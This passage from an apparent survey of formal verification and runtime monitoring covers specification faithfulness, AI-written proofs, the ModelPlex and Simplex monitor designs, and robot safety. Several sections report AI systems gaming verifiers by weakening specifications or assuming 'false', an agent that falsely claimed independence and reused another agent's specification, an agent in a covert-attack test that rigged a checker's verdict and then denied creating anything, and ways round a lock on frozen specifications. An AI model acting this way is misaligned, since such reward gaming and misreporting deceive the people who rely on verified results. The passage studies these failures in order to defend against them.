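Trace validation can detect a model that allows too little, but not one that allows too much, since a model that allowed every possible step would match every recording. Howard and colleagues therefore also check the model against the safety properties, which such a model would violate. Neither check covers behaviour that the real program shows only in circumstances that nobody has recorded. The team's test program at first imitated the removal of nodes crudely, and the model was simplified to match. They did not find that a node could retire too early and leave the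 whole network stuck until they made both the test program and the model more realistic.

Altogether the project found six serious bugs before any affected customers. The most laborious part took an engineer about two months, although repeating the method on a second, simpler model took about a week. One bug could have produced two leaders at once, but it had done no harm because the platform's operators happened to add and remove nodes one at a time.

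In another case, the model checker took four seconds to find that a read request could return out-of-date data if it reached a leader that the other nodes had just replaced. The team then had to decide whether this behaviour was a fault. They concluded that it was acceptable for most uses and that the documentation should explain it more clearly.

### Requirements that nobody supplied

Each of these checks compares a specification with something else people have provided, such as a model, a set of mutants or a recording. If both contain the same mistake, the check does not expose it.

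*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) audits the payment software in a restaurant that Dubray owns. The software has to keep the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company in agreement. AI models wrote the code and did most of the audit. A hand-built formal model of the program's responses matched all 101 recorded steps. In mutation tests, removing either of two subtle rules from the formal model made it fail on exactly the three steps that involved that rule, which showed that the recordings were sensitive to errors.

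The recordings came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's system. When the register accidentally submits a payment twice, the company refuses the duplicate and returns the original's identifier. The register's code looked for the identifier in the part of the reply where the emulator put it. Dubray then sent a duplicate payment to the company's own test system, which put the identifier somewhere else. A whole set of recovery procedures could therefore never run with the version of the company's interface that the restaurant used. The code and the emulator were based on the same understanding of that interface, so comparing them could not have exposed the error.

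A systematic list, like the guide words in a HAZOP, can help people find forgotten conditions. In the audit, the model met its safety properties when the only possible failures were those the code's designers had planned for. It violated at least one property when any of five other failures could happen, such as the payment company approving only part of the sum. Dubray then went through every communication channel and asked what would happen if a request or reply got lost, a message arrived twice, or an answer was out of date or reported an error. These questions, together with the possibility of a crash between any two steps, exposed three kinds of problems that the model had left out, including one that could charge a customer twice for the same order.

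The list covered failures of machines and messages. An early version of the repair refunded customers automatically when a payment went wrong, and the model checker could analyse whether anyone might receive two refunds. Dubray, the restaurant's owner, then pointed out that the register could not limit refunds to particular employees, so the repair would in effect have let all staff issue them. The rule that only some employees may issue refunds was not in the code, the recordings or the model. The repair now leaves refunds to people who can log in to the payment company's website.

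## When AI writes the specification

The restaurant's refund rule came from a person, but developers now also ask AI systems to write specifications, often together with the programs that must meet them. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the system returns a program, the specification "the output is in increasing order" and a valid proof. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that a program that always returns an empty list also meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

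Proofs are becoming easier to produce. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs and proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On problems not used in training, all with human-written specifications, its success rate rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent. As proofs get easier, errors in the premises become a larger share of what can still go wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified. It identifies a specification that doesn't match its published standard as the largest remaining risk. Such a mismatch had caused an encoding error in the agents' version of FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on cryptographic keys.

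A **faithful specification** is a formal specification that means the same as the informal requirement it came from. If a specification is too weak, a wrong program can pass, and if it is too strong, a correct program can fail. Faithfulness does not close the whole specification gap. An AI system could translate "the robot never touches a detected person" perfectly, but the formula would still not protect someone in dark clothing whom the detector misses, because the English requirement covers only detected people.

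### Specifications that are easy to meet

If developers reward an AI system for every proof the verifier accepts, it may be easier for the system to change the specification than to improve the program. Ma and colleagues explain that the system can weaken the required result until it is trivially true, exclude difficult inputs, or insert an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) cites a model that learned to make its verifier assume "false", from which any statement follows.

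For a delivery robot, excluding difficult inputs means changing the world model. An agent that cannot prove that the robot stops in time on a wet floor could add to the model the premise that the floor is dry. The safety specification would stay the same, so engineers have to protect the world model as well.

Ma and colleagues check every submission for changes. Their software extracts the specification from the submitted program, compares it with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. The training rewards then make cheating unprofitable:

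| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| A partial proof of the original specification | 0 to 1 |
| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or less |

The comparison works because a trusted original exists. If the AI system also writes the first version, the software has no trusted version to compare it with.

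A specification can also go wrong when nobody rewards the model for weakening it. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three language models write specifications for 903 faulty programs. The models received each program and its requirement but weren't told that the program was faulty. A faulty program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. In 185 cases, the faulty program passed verification. The researchers classified 111 of these specifications as copying the program's mistake and the other 74 as too weak. This classification was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgements. The researchers also ran the models with their reasoning modes switched off.

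Copying the program into the specification makes the proof easier. One problem asked for the number of cells in a growing diamond pattern, and defined each diamond by adding cells to the previous one. The verifier could not finish the proof when a model followed this definition. Given only the program, the model copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the verifier accepted the result immediately. The formula happened to be right, but a developer who keeps whichever specification the verifier accepts will favour copies of wrong formulas too. According to Amster and colleagues, the tools SpecGen and AutoSpec select specifications this way.

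Giving the verifier's error messages back to the model doesn't reliably help. If the program is wrong, the message may lead the model to change a correct specification. Wang and colleagues found that one model wrote the most faithful specifications after a single round of repairs and did worse in later rounds.

Developers can ask one agent to write the specification and another, which hasn't seen the specification, to write the program. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) reports such an experiment with eligibility rules based on age and body mass index. In one case, the second agent wrote a comment about its "independent reading" of the rules, but its program called the first agent's specification to get the answer. The proof succeeded because it compared the specification with itself. A check of the program's structure caught the problem.

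### Scoring specifications by running them

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often AI systems write faithful specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, an agent writes one rule for which inputs are valid and another for which outputs are correct. The researchers then test the rules on concrete cases. The examples below come from a simple problem that asks for the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

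| Test case | A faithful rule | A faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accepts it | Rejects it, because the rule forbids repeated numbers |
| Invalid input: the list 3, 2, 3 | Rejects it | Accepts it, because the rule checks only the list's length |
| Correct output: −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Accepts it | Rejects it, because the rule allows only positions in the list |
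| Wrong output: 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Rejects it | Accepts it, because position 3 does contain 20 |

Specifications are logical statements, so a computer can't always run them. The software first uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test case. If the verifier can't prove either, the software compiles the specification into an ordinary program and runs that. A specification counts as correct only if it gives the right result on every test case.

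Many of the cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. These matter because a rule that accepts everything would pass any test made only of valid inputs and correct outputs. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex passed all such tests on 76.6 per cent of the problems, but on only 57.8 per cent when the tests also included invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote passing specifications for 77.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 51.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 21.5 and 25.5 per cent for three models with downloadable weights. All had at most 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and stronger models have appeared since. Some specifications failed only because of syntax errors, especially those from the weaker models, so the scores understate how often the models captured the intended meaning. A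 specification can also pass every test and still be wrong about a case the tests don't cover, so the scores overstate how many specifications are faithful to the problem.

A model that can write a correct program for a problem can still write a faulty specification for it. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems where each input had only one correct output and GPT-5.3 Codex had written a faulty specification. The same model solved 153 of them when asked for an ordinary program.

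AI-written specifications can be useful as tests even if they are incomplete. Lahiri describes a 2024 study in which language models wrote postconditions, which state what must be true when a function finishes. The programs came from Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool for inferring such conditions had missed. But a proof that a program meets these postconditions would give no assurance against the other seven in eight.

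### Translating the formal text back into English

Tests like those from Codeforces don't exist for most requirements, so developers may ask an AI model whether a specification matches its requirement. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, or about 26 per cent.

Amster and colleagues suggest that the requirement itself misleads the judge. A judge that already knows the program is supposed to sort a list is more likely to accept an incomplete description of sorting. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore splits the work:

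1. One model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement.
2. A second model compares this translation with the requirement, without seeing the formal text.

For example, one requirement was for a program that removes the first element of a list. The first model described the specification as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the second detected the mismatch.

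The researchers tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each made up of a requirement and a formal text in one of four languages. All 182 faulty pairs in Dafny passed verification. They were chosen because they pass, so the result doesn't measure how often verification misses a faulty specification, but it does show that passing can be worthless as evidence that the formal text matches the requirement. In about a third of all pairs, the researchers had reworded the formal text without changing its meaning, for instance by adding "and true", so that a judge couldn't score well just by spotting edits.

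The table gives the macro recall, which is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that the judge accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejected. A judge that accepted everything would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
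| Translation back into English, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement over the second method came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the judge missed more faults after translation, 11.6 per cent compared with 4.1 per cent. Someone who relies on the judge to reject faulty specifications might therefore prefer the method with the lower average score. In Dafny, translation reduced both kinds of error.

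Hiding the requirement from the translator seems to matter. When the researchers showed it the requirement, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs. But the method may help less as models improve. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 when given both texts. With translation, it scored within a point of its result with the list alone. The researchers ran this comparison only with a version of the tool that also shows the judge the formal text, and that version had done worse than the standard one in the main experiment. Mathesis, an earlier study of Lean statements, found that translating back did worse than showing one model both texts.

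All the pairs are short, and most of the faulty statements in Isabelle and Rocq simply negate the correct ones, which makes them easy to catch. Reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a safety specification many pages long.

### Frozen specifications and trust manifests

Philipp describes a system in which AI agents write every specification, proof and line of code, and a person reviews only the specifications. The agents build checkers for *solvers*, programs that decide whether any combination of values satisfies a set of conditions. If a solver finds a combination, anyone can test it against the conditions. If the solver reports that none exists, which might mean that a network has no route for an attack, there is no combination to test, so the solver also produces a certificate, a list of small reasoning steps that a checker can follow.

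The work proceeds in this order:

1. Agents write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle, together with a simple checker and a proof that the checker never accepts a certificate for a false claim.
2. A person judges whether the specification expresses what was meant, while other agents look for counterexamples.
3. The system freezes the specification. An agent that finds it unworkable can report the problem but cannot edit the text.
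4. Agents write a faster checker and prove it correct against a line-by-line copy of the specification.
5. A *trust manifest* lists everything that users must still take on trust, with a reason for each item. A tool rejects the work if it detects an unproved assumption that the manifest does not list.

The specifications and their copies come to about 5,100 lines, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified code. A person can review about 4 per cent of what the agents produced and let machines check the rest. The manifest also lists the programs that read the input files, and no person has reviewed these programs. The manifest is in effect an inventory of the trusted base, which most verified software lacks.

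Freezing protects a specification's *integrity* (nobody can change it after the review) but doesn't establish its *correctness* (it says what people intended). Philipp writes, "A wrong specification can be frozen." If the agents had frozen the rule that a sorted list must be in increasing order, they would have preserved its omission.

Engineers can test a specification's integrity directly by trying to break the lock that protects it. Philipp made three attempts to edit a frozen specification, and two succeeded because the lock guarded the editing tools but not ordinary shell commands. After repairs, all three attempts failed. But the lock still ran under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could get around it with a short Python program.

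Correctness has no comparable test. The agents had to specify the meaning of a language used inside a verifier, and separate agents reviewed the specification six times before the system froze it. The first four reviews found serious faults, although the specification had passed its authors' own tests each time. In the fourth, an agent constructed a false proof that the system reported as both validated and certified. The last two reviews found nothing serious, which is encouraging but does not prove that no faults remain. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and Philipp acknowledges that they may share blind spots, as even separate language models often do.

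A specification can also allow sabotage even when all its requirements are correct. One of the frozen specifications requires only that the checker never accept a false claim. A checker that secretly copied its input to an outsider would satisfy that specification, and no proof or lock would reveal the problem. Somebody would have to read the specification and notice that it doesn't require secrecy.

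*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes a similar lock, along with checks for vacuous passes and deliberate errors, before a person reviews the specification.

### What an AI reviewer's approval is worth

An AI reviewer's objections are easier to trust than its approval, much as a solver's answer is easier to trust when it comes with a certificate. If the reviewer objects to the sorting specification, it can give the empty list as an example, and the developer can see the problem without trusting the reviewer. But the reviewer can't give a certificate when it approves a specification, because there is no formal version of what the developer wants for a checker to compare the specification with.

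AI reviewers reduce the need for human trust when they find faults that people can confirm. But if developers stop reading the specifications that the reviewer approves, they are trusting the reviewer instead. Suppose 20 of 100 specifications are faulty, and a reviewer catches three quarters of these and approves all the others. It approves 85 specifications, of which 5 are faulty, so the share that are faulty falls from 20 to about 6 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a developer who reads only the rejected specifications will not see the five faulty ones that were approved.

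People can still catch faults that a proof leaves hidden. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) describes an online banking case study in which an AI model turned the rules for transfers into a formal specification. The model left out the condition that users may take money only from their own accounts. The main theorem, that transfers never change the total amount of money, was still provable because any money taken from one account goes into another, no matter who owns them. Farchi found the omission by reading the specification. The original rules included the condition, so a tool like claimcheck might also have caught the omission.

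To show that AI review can replace some human reading, researchers would need to know how often it misses faults. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, report success on all 164 problems in a standard programming benchmark, with an AI audit as the final judge. That result depends on the audit's accuracy. To test the audit, they built 12 pairs of sound and defective packages. This is the right kind of test, but the sample is very small. Even if an audit caught all 12 defects, its true miss rate could be as high as 22 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

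A more direct experiment would give the same specifications to people alone, people with an AI reviewer, and the AI reviewer alone, then count the faults each group missed, including requirements that nobody wrote down. The benchmarks described above all treat the written requirement as correct, so they cannot show whether an AI reviewer would notice that a specification doesn't cover a person the robot's sensor misses. The comparison should include people because they write faulty specifications too. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a study that found ten specification errors in six verified systems.

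Error rates for honest mistakes may not apply to an AI system that has learned to get specifications past a reviewer. Testing this requires a writer that is trying to deceive. Philipp first asked AI agents to attack the system covertly. One agent changed the code that prints the checker's verdict so that a hidden setting made it report a rejected proof as verified, and the agent then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. But the agents' safety training made them refuse or stop, so the final tests used a fixed list of known tricks.

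## Monitoring the assumptions during operation

People review specifications and world models before a system starts work. Once it is running, a program called a monitor can keep comparing sensor readings with the world model. The guarantee then no longer depends on the model holding the whole time, but it does depend on the monitor detecting any departure from the model in time and on the system having a safe fallback, such as stopping. For example, a guarantee for a delivery robot need not assume that a corridor will stay dry if the robot can detect a wet floor and slow down before it needs its brakes.

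### Deriving the monitor from the model

The monitor has to check the steps that the proof relied on, because an alarm based only on the safety condition comes too late. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows this with a water tank. If the alarm sounds when the water rises above the rim, the tank has already overflowed.

In their example, a controller sets the flow f into the tank at least once every ε seconds. If x is the current level and m the maximum, the model allows only flows that cannot fill the tank before the next decision:

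> f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 99.5, and the controller runs at least once a second. It may then let in up to 0.5 litres a second. ModelPlex derives three tests from such a model:

- The **controller monitor** checks each command before the valves move. It would reject an inflow of 0.8 litres a second and substitute a command that the proof covers.
- The **model monitor** compares successive measurements. If the controller chose 0.5 litres a second and the level rose by 0.6 litres in one second, the model cannot explain the change.
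- The **prediction monitor** checks whether a command would stay safe until the next measurement even if the real flow differed from the model by an agreed amount.

The third test is necessary because the model monitor can detect a deviation only after it has happened. If a leaking valve adds 0.1 litres a second, the tank in the example overflows before any measurement reveals the leak. A prediction monitor that allows for a deviation of 0.1 would limit the inflow to 0.4.

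Someone still has to supply the figure of 0.1. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if reality can depart from the model without limit. The figure is a disturbance bound, like those engineers set for reachability proofs, but the prediction only has to cover the time until the next measurement, so errors have less time to build up.

The model monitor checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the current one. A theorem prover reduces this check to arithmetic that a small processor can evaluate, and proves that any pair of measurements passing the arithmetic test also fits the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to the RSS rules for cars, explains that plugging in the measurements finishes the proof at run time. Deriving the controller monitors took less than half a minute in each of four timed case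 studies. Writing such tests by hand is risky. For instance, the tank's program resets a clock at the start of each cycle, and an engineer might wrongly require the clock to read zero when the next measurement arrives.

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turned such monitors into verified machine code and tested them on a small wheeled robot. A deliberately faulty controller accelerated the robot to 25 cm/s as it approached an obstacle. The monitor intervened about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare.

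This experiment tested the response to a bad command, for which the fallback is proven safe. No such proof exists when the surroundings violate the model. The program then reports the violation and hands control to unverified code. Bohrer and colleagues simulated this with hostile obstacles and large disturbances, and the monitor detected the violations. Their account of the outcome is inconsistent, because they report in the text that the fallback kept the robot safe but refer in a caption to collisions that the environment caused.

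### A backup controller

Many systems with a monitor follow the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has an unverified main controller that performs well, a simpler, verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *recoverable* if the backup controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. The decision module has to switch while the state is still recoverable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but is in a state where no controller can prevent the crash.

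The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. Suppose the delivery robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s, its top speed, and needs 1.4 m to stop. If the module checks the robot's position every 0.1 s, the robot covers 0.2 m between checks, so the backup must take over when the wall is 1.6 m away. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module can return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable.

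The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. As with the SARA shield for robot arms, the safety argument does not depend on how the main controller makes decisions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup controller with checks at run time.

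Simplex removes the need to trust the main controller, but its switching rule still depends on a world model. An F-16 with a damaged wing, for example, might need more height to pull up than the software calculates. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts Simplex with ModelPlex, whose monitors check the whole model as well as the commands.

The decision module and the backup also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If all three programs share an operating system and it crashes, the protection is lost.

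### Checking a disturbance bound in flight

Monitors can also detect that a disturbance bound is becoming doubtful before the system breaks it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, did this for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that was learning to follow a path up and down. Their software works as follows:

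1. It measures how far the quadrotor's acceleration departs from the model's prediction.
2. From these measurements, it estimates a range for the disturbance at each height and speed, which should contain the true value with a probability of 95 per cent.
3. It uses the ranges to compute a set of safe states and a safe controller, which takes over at the edge of the set.
4. Between these computations, each new measurement updates the probability that the current range is right. If the probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over even when the quadrotor is well inside the set.

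The fourth step makes the quadrotor fly more conservatively when the data don't match the model. In one flight, the software replaced a conservative initial bound on the disturbances with an estimate from only ten seconds of data, which was too narrow. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances close to the limits of that bound, and the safe controller repeatedly kept it away from the ground. After 20 seconds of data, the software computed a better bound and the quadrotor resumed its path.

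In another experiment, the software assumed a disturbance of at most 2 m/s² in either direction. After about 45 seconds, the researchers started a floor fan that they had left out of the model. Without the fourth step, the quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground. With it, the safe controller took over near the floor, and the quadrotor avoided the affected region for the rest of the flight.

Fisac and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the check is useful beyond what they proved. The demonstration is clear, but the conditions favoured early detection. The fan's effect grew as the quadrotor descended, so the first suspicious measurements came while it could still climb. A sudden gust close to the floor might have given no warning. An external camera system also helped by supplying the quadrotor's position.

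The theory also reduces what engineers must trust. Reachability software gives each state a safety value, and states with equal values form contours around the danger. Fisac and colleagues prove that the safe controller works if the disturbance bound is right everywhere on just one contour between the quadrotor and the danger, even if it is wrong elsewhere. But estimating the probability that the bound is right along a whole contour was practical for only about 25 sample points, so the experiments checked the bound only at the quadrotor's current state, which gives no guarantee for the whole flight.

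### When the warning comes too late

For the delivery robot, an engineer might install a wheel-slip sensor, which compares wheel speed with the robot's speed over the floor. The wheels hardly slip at a steady speed, so the sensor detects weak grip only once hard braking has begun. Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s when it detects a person 1.5 m away. It covers 0.4 m before the brakes engage, which leaves 1.1 m. Even if the sensor then detects the wet floor immediately, the robot needs another 2 m to stop, and the fallback doesn't help because the robot is already braking.

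The robot could test the floor earlier by braking hard for a moment every few metres. Gentle braking would not be enough, because a wet floor may still have enough grip for it. Even a hard test measures grip only under the wheels, while an emergency stop depends on the floor ahead. The engineers would also have to assume that grip does not change much over the next few metres, which is false at the edge of a puddle.

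A camera that recognises wet floors could look ahead, but it would have to do so from far enough away. In the worst case, the robot detects the puddle and the person at the same moment. If the puddle begins 1.3 m away, the distances are

> 0.4 m (reaction) + 0.9 m (braking on dry floor) + 0.2 m (braking on wet floor) = 1.5 m

so the camera must recognise the puddle from more than 1.3 m. The premise that the floor is always dry has become a premise about a camera, which a laboratory can test on hundreds of floors.

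The engineers could also limit the robot to 1.5 m/s, so that it stops within about 1.43 m even on the wet floor. The slip sensor could still detect a more slippery surface, such as oil, so that the robot could drive more slowly afterwards.

### Assumptions that a monitor cannot check

A monitor can test an assumption only through something it measures. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors reveal only part of their state. Its monitors detect violations through their physical effects, which does not help if the first measurable effect is the accident. If the delivery robot's sensor misses a person in dark clothing, the monitor receives readings that fit an empty corridor. The laser sensor on Bohrer and colleagues' robot typically detected about 94 per cent of obstacles indoors, but their proof assumes that the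 sensor's readings are correct.

A second sensor helps only if it does not fail in the same situations as the first. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of common-mode failure in systems that use the same data and internal representations to predict the future and to choose or score actions. In their hypothetical example, a robot loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and takes it, and a delay then leaves too little time to stop. A monitor that used the robot's own record of obstacles would also miss the obstacle. Krentsel and colleagues make a similar point about software, where monitors that AI agents write from the same requirements and model may inherit their omissions. They recommend that operators review these monitors and add independent measurements.

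Some systems also lack an obvious fallback. A delivery robot can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Hobbs and colleagues describe backup controllers that put an aircraft into a safe circling pattern or a spacecraft into a safe orbit. Stopping an AI agent does not recall an email it has sent or reverse a payment, and switching off a DNA synthesiser does not destroy the DNA it has already made.

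Irreversible actions have to be checked before they are taken. Krentsel and colleagues propose that when an agent faces an open question and no responsible person is available, it should take only actions that someone can reverse, such as changes to an isolated copy of a system. Irreversible actions should require explicit approval, which adds the approver's judgement to the trusted base.

An agent can also help monitor its surroundings. When Anthropic's models reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated, their requirements did not include stopping if the environment did not match its description. Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding a duty to stop and report. This could help with honest mistakes, but it relies on the agent to recognise the mismatch and obey.

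### Revising the model after deployment

A monitor's alarm can also show engineers what to correct. Krentsel and colleagues propose an outer loop around the usual cycle of writing and verifying a program. When evidence weakens confidence in the system, before or after deployment, the people responsible for it should:

1. Preserve the evidence needed to reproduce what happened.
2. Work out whether the program, the requirements, the world model, the evaluator or a safeguard has to change.
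3. Revise whatever was at fault.
4. Write and verify the program again.
5. Release it gradually, with limits on who it can affect, conditions for stopping and a tested way to recover.

For the key-value store that regenerated its test data, this would mean closing both gaps and perhaps adding a monitor that checks whether the store returns what clients wrote. The new version would first serve a small group of users.

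An agent can also consult a person before anything goes wrong. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent that has handled thousands of refunds below $100 should refer its first four-figure refund to a person. Corrections can become outdated too. For example, a longer time limit that compensates for a slow web service should be removed once somebody repairs the service.

This approach works well when early failures are small and people can recover from them. Gradual release limits the damage from frequent faults, but engineers learn little from it about rare ones. Suppose 100 delivery robots work for 30 days without an accident. By the statistical rule of three, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that accidents happen less than about once in 1,000 robot-days. A fleet of 10,000 robots could still have up to about ten accidents a day.

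If the first failure is catastrophic, nobody may be able to use the evidence from it. Releasing a DNA synthesiser to only one laboratory does not limit the harm if that laboratory makes a pathogen that spreads. Engineers therefore need to detect violated assumptions before they cause harm. The delivery robot can record every stop longer than 1.4 m, even in an empty corridor, so its owner can learn about the wet floor before anyone gets hurt. But somebody must first have identified stopping distance as an assumption worth recording.
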